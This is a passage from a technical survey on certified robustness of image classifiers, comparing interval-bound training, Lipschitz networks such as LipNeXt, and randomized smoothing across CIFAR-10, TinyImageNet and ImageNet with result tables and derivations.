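| MTL-IBP | 64.03 | 7.48 | 0.76 | 27.73 |

The MTL-IBP network misclassifies nearly nine tenths of the images it fails to certify. A perfect verifier could add at most 0.76 points to its certified accuracy. As on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP mainly by classifying more images correctly.

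Kaulen and colleagues then applied their search for Pareto fronts to this dataset, and the scores rose more than they had on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives natural and certified accuracy in per cent. For the 2026 search, they list two networks for each method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | Original papers | 2025 benchmark | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|
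| IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

They describe MTL-IBP's improvement as about two points, but their figures are 3.8 points higher in natural accuracy and 2.9 points higher in certified accuracy than the 2025 benchmark's. They attribute the improvement mostly to a smaller weight on the interval loss and to different radii during training. The new network's certified accuracy is also 2.5 points higher than that of the distilled network of Melis and colleagues, at almost the same natural accuracy, so tuning helped more here than distillation from a teacher.

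SABR gains much more, with ten points of natural accuracy and eight of certified accuracy. It trailed MTL-IBP by 6.8 points of certified accuracy in the 2025 benchmark and now trails by 1.8, so most of the apparent difference between the two methods came from tuning. Another SABR network on the new front has a natural accuracy of 42.10% and a certified accuracy of 27.42%. With the weighting used for CIFAR-10, it scores higher than the best MTL-IBP network if natural accuracy has a weight above 0.58. The threshold was 0.17 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the case for MTL-IBP is stronger here.

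These fronts are less certain than those for CIFAR-10. Only two MTL-IBP networks were on the final front, and they are almost identical. For SABR, the fast verifiers that guided the search had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with the final verifier, so the search may have missed better networks. The search also used the test images for tuning. Kaulen and colleagues measured how much this inflated the results on CIFAR-10, but not on TinyImageNet.

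The new MTL-IBP certified accuracy of 30.67% is only 2.5 points below the 33.16% adversarial accuracy that the same CNN7 architecture reaches with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding gap is about seven points at either radius. Large further gains on TinyImageNet will probably require bigger networks or more data.

With larger networks, though, the verifier can again limit certified accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes two newer MTL-IBP networks. The standard CNN7 has a certified accuracy of 27.81%, and α,β-CROWN timed out on 2.36% of the test images. A wider CNN7 has a certified accuracy of 28.35%, with timeouts on 4.01%, so a perfect verifier could raise it to at most 32.36%.

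### What 200 classes and larger images cost

TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so a verifier has to show that 199 margins are positive, compared with nine for a ten-class dataset. The extra classes add little computation for interval bounds because they affect only the last layer. CROWN-IBP carries a separate linear formula back through the network for each class, and Mao and colleagues report that its original form cannot scale to datasets like TinyImageNet. Loss fusion solves this problem by bounding the loss directly, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes.

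The shortcut may lower certified accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues switched it off on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy rose by 3.8 points over the 2025 benchmark. The gain was 0.06 points on TinyImageNet, where they apparently kept the shortcut.

A 64 × 64 image has 12,288 values, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a larger image increases the number of outputs but not the number of weights. Training has to keep about four times as many intermediate values in memory, and interval training stores a lower and an upper bound for each. Branch and bound also has about four times as many ReLUs that it might have to split. Kaulen and colleagues needed a time limit of 250 seconds per image on TinyImageNet to keep their fronts unchanged, compared with 100 seconds on CIFAR-10.

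Larger images also loosen ℓ∞ bounds directly. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, a neuron connected to all n input values with equal weights whose squares sum to 1 can change by up to √n·ε. At ε = 1/255, this is 0.43 for TinyImageNet and 1.52 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph. In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the same neuron can change by at most ε, however many pixels the image has. This is one reason deterministic certification of full-size ImageNet has mostly used the ℓ2 norm.

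### Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, set out how a limit on a network's sensitivity becomes a certificate. Let F(x) be the vector of all class scores. The network has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖₂ for all images x and x′

The certificate follows in three steps:

1. A perturbation of length at most ε moves the score vector by at most L·ε.
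2. To reduce the margin m between the correct class and a rival as much as possible, the movement should lower the correct score and raise the rival's equally. Each then changes by L·ε/√2, since the squares of the two changes must add up to at most (L·ε)².
3. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2·L·ε/√2 = √2·L·ε.

The prediction cannot change if

m > √2·L·ε

where m is the margin over the closest rival. Suppose that L = 1 and m = 0.3. The certified radius is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212, or about 54/255. The image passes at radius 36/255 but not at 72/255 or 108/255, the other two radii that researchers in this area report. Passing at the three radii takes margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

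In the ℓ∞ norm the factor is 2 instead of √2, as it was for the ℓ∞-distance networks at 8/255.

Checking a Lipschitz certificate takes one evaluation of the network, no more computation than the prediction itself, while a verifier needs up to 1,000 seconds for a hard image. If the margin is too small, the Lipschitz check fails even though the image may still be robust, and extra computing time does not help.

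A certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary, by an amount that depends on how steadily the scores change. For two classes, Brau and colleagues take F to be the difference between the scores, with Lipschitz constant L = 1. Then |F(x)| never exceeds the distance from x to the boundary, so it is a valid radius. It equals that distance only if F changes at the maximum rate L allows all the way to the boundary, and is too small if F is flatter along the way.

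### Keeping the bound tight

Every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value for a typical trained network. The simple way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The constant of a ReLU is 1.

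The product can be far too large. Suppose the first of two layers doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the estimate is 4, and a margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of about 14/255 instead of 54/255. The error compounds with depth, so an estimate that is 10% too high per layer is about 21 times too high over 32 layers.

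Orthogonal matrices avoid this. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so a stack of them has a constant of exactly 1, as the product predicts. Researchers have found several ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal or close to it during training:

- The Cayley transform (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) gives an orthogonal matrix whenever A is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping A across its diagonal reverses every sign. Training adjusts A freely, and the layer uses the transformed matrix.
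- Skew orthogonal convolutions use the matrix exponential of A instead, approximated by the first terms of its series.
- Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale an ordinary weight matrix so that it cannot stretch any input. Training then tends to push the matrix towards orthogonality.

The first two add a slow computation to every training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weights orthogonal throughout training, so it needs no conversion. Each step multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because the steps are small, three to five terms of the exponential's power series are usually enough. To remove the small errors that build up, the program replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

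LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Instead of ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, it takes the absolute value of some channels, which preserves the size of every number.

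These constants hold in exact arithmetic, so the caveat about rounding errors from the first section applies here too.

### Why residual blocks were an obstacle

Deep image classifiers usually consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where x is the block's input and g is a few layers. Adding the input makes deep networks much easier to train, but it also makes the product bound loose. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the block is 1 + 1 = 2, and for twelve such blocks it is 2¹² = 4,096. The true constant may be far lower, because x and g(x) can partly cancel. For example, if g(x) = −0.5x, the block computes 0.5x, so its true constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

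In an ordinary block, g contains an activation function, so there is no efficient way to account for the cancellation. In 2023, Kai Hu, Zou and colleagues made g a single linear layer and moved the activation outside the block. The sum x + Wx is then the linear map (I + W)x, whose spectral norm they could estimate directly. In the example, this norm is 0.5. They called the architecture LiResNet and used it to bring deterministic certificates to ImageNet.

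They also changed the loss for datasets with many classes, so that it increases the correct class's margin over all rival classes at once. Earlier losses increased the margin over only the closest rival, which keeps changing during training when there are hundreds of rivals. LipNeXt still uses the new loss.

### Results on CIFAR and TinyImageNet

The table shows natural accuracy and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, in per cent, from results that Hu and colleagues report or collect. BRONet is a 2025 convolutional design with orthogonal layers. "Generated" means the training data included images from a diffusion model.

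| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Data | Natural | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | original | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | original | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | original | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | original | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
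| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | generated | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | original | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | generated | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75M | original | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | original | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
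| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | original | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On CIFAR-10 with the original data, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raises natural accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated data mainly improves certified accuracy. For the 256-million-parameter network, it raises certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points and natural accuracy by 3.2 points.

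When the training data are the same, the choice of layer matters little. With generated images, seven older layer designs all score between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. BRONet scores 78.3%, and LipNeXt reaches 79.2% with about four times as many parameters. LipNeXt's lead is larger on TinyImageNet, where it beats a BRONet of similar size by 3.0 points without generated data. A new Lipschitz layer that beats an older one by several points on CIFAR-10 should therefore be compared with it again on the same training data.

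The differences between neighbouring columns give the share of images whose certificates end between two radii:

| Dataset and data | Misclassified | Correct, below 36/255 | 36/255 to 72/255 | 72/255 to 108/255 | 108/255 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 15.0 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 7.3 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 42.6 | 13.3 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 22.2 |
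| CIFAR-100, generated | 36.4 | 8.4 | 16.0 | 10.9 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet, original | 54.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 18.0 |

The rows use the largest LipNeXt network for each dataset. Certified accuracy falls fairly evenly as the radius grows. About half of the correctly classified images remain certified up to a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 with original data, compared with two fifths on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, misclassification still accounts for far more of the uncertified images than the loss of certificates across all the radii.

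A ranking at a single radius would hide AOL's tradeoff between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at a larger radius. AOL correctly classifies 13.4 percentage points fewer CIFAR-10 images than the larger LipNeXt network trained on the same data, but certifies 5.7 points more at a radius of 108/255.

Hu and colleagues report no adversarial accuracies in their main results, so we cannot tell how many of the uncertified images can be attacked and how many are unresolved. Knowing this would be especially useful for a Lipschitz method, because it would show how much accuracy is lost because the certificate is loose.

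Some of these ℓ2 certificates also guarantee ℓ∞ robustness. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 111/255. LipNeXt with generated data certifies 55.8% of the images at 108/255, so it should certify roughly 55% at 111/255, and all of those certificates cover the ℓ∞ ball. This nearly equals the 55.99% that Mao and colleagues report for IBP training, although LipNeXt was not trained for ℓ∞ robustness. LipNeXt's natural accuracy is also 25 points higher. The comparison favours LipNeXt, which has far more parameters and uses extra data. The best ℓ∞ methods still certify about ten percentage points more than LipNeXt.

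On TinyImageNet, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 has the same ℓ2 size as the ball of radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt certifies slightly under 18% of TinyImageNet test images at this radius, compared with 30.67% for the best MTL-IBP network.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report results at radii of 36/255 and 1.0, the second of which is more common in work on randomized smoothing. They trained a separate network for each radius. A dash marks a missing result.

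| Network | Parameters | Data | Natural, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Natural, 1.0 | Certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | original | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83M | generated | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | original | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | generated | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | original | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
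| LipNeXt | 2B | original | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The same radius allows a smaller change to each pixel value in a larger image. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 36/255 changes each value by about 0.09 brightness steps in a 224 × 224 photograph and 0.65 steps in a CIFAR-10 image. A radius of 1.0 on ImageNet gives 0.66 steps, so by this measure it is the closer match to CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Certified accuracy is 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1.0, compared with 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255.

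Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads earlier work by 3 points at the smaller radius. It has that lead over BRONet trained without generated data, but BRONet trained with generated data comes within 0.5 points of LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of the parameters. At radius 1.0, LipNeXt leads by 8.2 points, but the only other Lipschitz model in the table is a LiResNet with 51 million parameters.

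Experiments on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at radius 1.0 provide better evidence that larger networks help. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 2,048 and then to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of width quadrupled the number of parameters. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, but was 26.8% with 128.

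In the same experiments, adding classes lowers both certified and natural accuracy. The network with a width of 4,096 certifies 30.0% of the images with 400 classes but only 21.1% with 1,000, and its natural accuracy drops from 51.7% to 40.2%.

### VGG-16 in the verification competition

The largest image classifier in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. The benchmark has 18 instances and a total time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and two other tools proved 15 each.

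This seems to contradict the results above, since verifiers struggle with a CNN7 that has about a tenth as many parameters. The perturbations probably explain the difference. They range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values (224 × 224 positions with three colours each), which the benchmark's description calls pixels. The description does not give the number of perturbed pixels or the radius for each instance, so the 18 proofs cannot be sorted by difficulty.

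A single-pixel instance is much easier than you would expect from the network's size. VGG-16's first layer applies 64 filters of size 3 × 3, so one pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of its 3.2 million outputs. The others stay fixed, so their ReLUs need no splitting. The change spreads further in later layers, but because it starts small, most neurons in those layers remain stable.

Even when every pixel may change, the proof is easy if the radius is small enough, because the bounds tighten as the radius shrinks. The parameter count is also a poor predictor of the number of cases, since about three quarters of VGG-16's parameters are in one fully connected layer with only 4,096 outputs.

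The 18 proofs show that a verifier can load a network of this size, propagate bounds through all its layers and finish within minutes. They don't measure certified accuracy on ImageNet, which would require running the verifier on a random sample of test images, with every pixel allowed to vary within a fixed radius. For comparison, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of the competition's 60 instances for CNN7 networks with certified training. Kaulen had selected those instances to include many hard cases.

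## Randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, the best Lipschitz network in the previous section certifies 22.4% of the ImageNet validation images. Researchers using randomized smoothing have certified more than half of the ImageNet images they tested at that radius. Smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works with networks of any architecture or size. However, its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to a vote over many runs of the network, not to the network itself.

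### From votes to a radius

Lécuyer and colleagues used smoothing to build the first certified ImageNet classifier, but their radii were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest ℓ2 radius that the votes alone can justify. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and proceed as follows:

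1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true vote share, which is the share it would get over infinitely many copies. The bound is too high with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If p is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise, certify the candidate class within the radius

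R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Step 2 uses new noise because the class that won the first vote may have done so partly by luck.

The formula describes a worst case. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The votes establish that the candidate class covers at least a share p of the original cloud, but not which part. In the worst case, the candidate class fills one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. The candidate's share then falls to

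Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose σ = 0.5. If the candidate gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, p is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. The radius is 1.14 with 99,000 votes and 1.91 with all 100,000, so the last 1% of the votes adds more to the radius than the 9% before it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius is tight, meaning that for any longer perturbation, there is a classifier with the same vote share that changes its answer. A particular network can still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. In an example adapted from theirs, σ = 1 and a classifier on a line answers B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. A gets 54% of the votes at 0 and more at every other point, so no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's answer from A. Yet the certified radius at 0 is only 0.1, and more samples would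 not increase it.

The procedure also treats all the votes against the candidate as if they went to a single rival. A more general formula uses an upper bound on the runner-up's share:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an image even if the top class has less than half the votes. With shares of 45% and 20%, for example, the radius is 0.36σ, while the usual procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues chose the usual procedure because it is simpler and they found that the remaining votes mostly go to one other class. The difference matters more at high noise levels, which spread the votes over more classes.

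### The usual protocol and its cost

Most later papers keep σ at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 and use the same 100,000 samples and failure probability of 0.001. Researchers usually train the network on noisy images with the same σ, because an ordinary network classifies them poorly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images for which the procedure returns the correct class and a radius of at least r.

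Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. On one graphics card, a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and an ImageNet image took 110 seconds. At that rate, the whole ImageNet validation set would take 64 days. A score of 50% on 500 images has a standard error of 2.2 points, so if two methods are tested on different samples, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one is better.

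Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65% of the images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. Attackers can also exploit abstention. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the program abstains much of the time even though the true majority has not changed.

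### The cap set by sampling

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, since a finite sample cannot rule out a small share of dissenting votes. If all n votes agree and the failure probability is α, the lower confidence bound is α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is

R_max = σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the cap is 3.81σ. The cap grows very slowly with the number of samples. A million samples raise it to 4.35σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million, or more than seven hours per ImageNet image on the 2019 hardware. A larger σ is the practical way to raise the cap, but it lowers accuracy, as the results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show (in per cent):

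| σ | Cap | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy drops from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at 1.0. The zero does not measure the classifier's robustness, because no result of the vote could have produced a radius of 1.0. The paper's summary table wrongly lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, which is above the cap of 1.91. The detailed table in the appendix lists the same 19% under σ = 1.0.

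Published scores usually come from the best σ for each radius. A row such as "61% at 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0" therefore combines results from several classifiers, none of which reaches all three figures.

### Better networks under the same certificate

The certificate of 2019 is still in general use. Scores have risen because researchers found networks that classify noisy images more consistently.

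*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the vote. An attack averages the network's class probabilities over a few noisy copies of an image and looks for the perturbation that most lowers the average for the correct class. The network then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image. Ordinary adversarial training of the network gave noticeably worse certificates, because it doesn't target the average.

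In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues applied randomized smoothing without training any models. They used off-the-shelf models, placing a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, in front of a standard classifier. The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to the two networks together. They reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

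The denoiser, however, estimates the noise imperfectly. If ε is the noise in units of σ and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the classifier receives the image x + σ(ε − ε̂), which moves further from x as σ grows. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) therefore searches for noise that the denoiser handles especially badly and fine-tunes the classifier on the resulting images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner et al., 2025) drops the denoiser and pretrains a single network to give similar internal representations to copies of an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tunes it to classify.

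The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a percentage, using the best σ for each radius. The figures for the 2022 fine-tuned denoiser method come from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data, 2019 | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 |
| Denoiser and fine-tuned classifier, 2022 | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
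| Consistent representations, 2025 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Denoiser and worst-case noise, 2025 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

"Extra data" means pretraining plus learning from unlabelled images. It raised SmoothAdv's score by eight points at radius 0.25 but made no difference at 1.0 or beyond. At the two smaller radii, SmoothAdv's 2019 result with extra data is still higher than both 2025 results, so a new method that scores a few points higher there may do so because of its training data. Progress since 2019 is clearer at radius 1.0.

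On ImageNet, the newer methods lead at every radius:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 26 | 20 |
| Denoiser and fine-tuned classifier, 2022 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Consistent representations, 2025 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | – |
| Denoiser and worst-case noise, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

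The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also measured the denoiser row, whereas Lei and colleagues used 500 images. At radius 1.5, the last row's 16-point lead over Lei and colleagues' method is too large to be due to chance alone.

The models have also grown. The two 2019 papers used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a pretrained classifier with 87 million. Running time has therefore become a second basis for comparison. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on the same graphics card. With 10,000 samples, the 2022 denoiser took almost four minutes per ImageNet image, and a variant with several denoising steps and repeated votes took 52 minutes. Lei and colleagues' own larger network took 1 minute 41 seconds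 with 100,000 samples.

Carlini and colleagues reported 71% at radius 0.5 for the 2022 method, but in reruns with off-the-shelf models, Lei and colleagues got 61.0% and Hedayatnia and colleagues 62%. Both reruns used 10,000 samples, but that probably explains little of the difference. Raising the number of samples from 10,000 to 100,000 for one of Lei and colleagues' own networks only increased its score from 62.6% to 63.0%. The choice of classifier is a more likely cause, since Lei and colleagues used one that correctly classifies 81.35% of unmodified validation images. A comparison of two smoothing methods should therefore use the same pretrained classifier for both.

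### Large ℓ2 radii

Certifying a radius of 3.0 with σ = 1.0 requires an almost unanimous vote. The lower confidence bound on the top class's probability must reach Φ(3) = 99.87%, so at most three of 10,000 samples, or about a hundred of 100,000, can be assigned to other classes.

Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 29% at this radius, with a natural accuracy of 68%. The smoothed classifier fails on 32% of the images before any attack, and another 39% have certificates that end before 3.0. More samples could extend some of these certificates, because the cap with 10,000 samples is 3.2σ, only just above the radius. Raising σ would lower natural accuracy, and *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that raising it also has a limit. A typical noise vector has length σ√d for an image with d values, which is about 14 on CIFAR-10 even at σ = 0.25. If a class occupies a small or narrow region,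 most noisy copies of its images land outside it. The certified radius for that class first grows with σ, then shrinks, and drops to zero when the class loses the vote everywhere.

The best σ varies from image to image, but if it is chosen separately for each, a perturbation might change the choice, and a certificate for one σ doesn't carry over to another. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) solve this by smoothing the choice as well. One smoothed network picks σ and certifies a radius within which its choice stays fixed. A second classifies the image with that σ and certifies a radius for the classification. The prediction is certified within the smaller of the two radii, and each step gets half of the permitted failure probability. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

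On ImageNet, the combined classifier certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. An off-the-shelf classifier certified 64.4% and 0% with σ fixed at 0.5, and 47.8% and 24.0% with σ = 1.0. The combined classifier falls between these two settings at both radii. It looks weak in a table that picks the best σ for each radius, but someone who must deploy a single classifier may well prefer it. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, instead adapt the denoising to the image and report gains in both certified and natural accuracy on ImageNet.

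### ℓ∞ radii in high dimension

By the conversion from the first section, an ℓ2 radius of R covers an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d:

| Dataset | Values (d) | ℓ∞ radius that ℓ2 radius 0.5 covers | ℓ2 radius needed for 2/255 | ℓ2 radius needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ works surprisingly well at radius 2/255. SmoothAdv with extra data certifies 63% of images at ℓ2 radius 0.5, and therefore at least 63% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. That is about two points below the best bound-propagation network discussed above (65.08%) and 11 points above the smoothing method in the comparison by Mao and colleagues. Smoothing is well behind at 8/255. SmoothAdv with pretraining certifies 25% at ℓ2 radius 1.75, while SortNet certifies 41.78% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

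On ImageNet, certifying 8/255 with 100,000 samples would require σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm, so one might hope that some other noise suits ℓ∞. Two results from 2020 largely rule this out. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) covers a family of noise distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. For a fixed noise variance, the largest ℓp radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as

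1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), for p > 2

For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same factor as in the conversion from ℓ2, so the dependence on d with Gaussian noise is about as good as possible.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the restriction to one family. They consider any noise distribution that gives ℓp robustness within ε for every base classifier whose top class leads the runner-up by a score gap δ. For 99% of the pixels, the variance of the noise must be at least proportional to

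d^(1 − 2/p)·ε²·(1 − δ)/δ²

For ℓ∞ the first factor is d, so the standard deviation must grow in proportion to √d·ε. They conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information in the image, leaving a trivial classifier.

The theorem establishes only that the noise must be large. Whether large noise ruins the classifier depends on the images. Cohen and colleagues had already given a construction that bears on this:

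1. Take a smoothed classifier for small images with noise σ and certified radius R.
2. Double the height and width of the images, and let the new classifier average each 2 × 2 block before using the old one.
3. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier can use noise of 2σ and give exactly the same votes.
4. Its ℓ2 radius is therefore 2R. Because √d has also doubled, its ℓ∞ radius is unchanged.

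The noise grows as much as the theorem requires, but accuracy does not fall, so higher resolution alone need not make ℓ∞ certification worse. It helps only if the classifier can use the extra detail under so much noise.

### Other noise and more information

The barriers concern norms with p > 2. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values, certified accuracy depends heavily on the type of noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for networks trained on noisy images. At ℓ1 radius 2.0, uniform noise gives 43.7% certified accuracy, compared with about 17% for Laplace noise. The paper's own method avoids most of the sampling by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network, and runs nearly ten times as fast. However, its guarantee assumes that the approximation follows the network closely,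 which the original theorem does not require.

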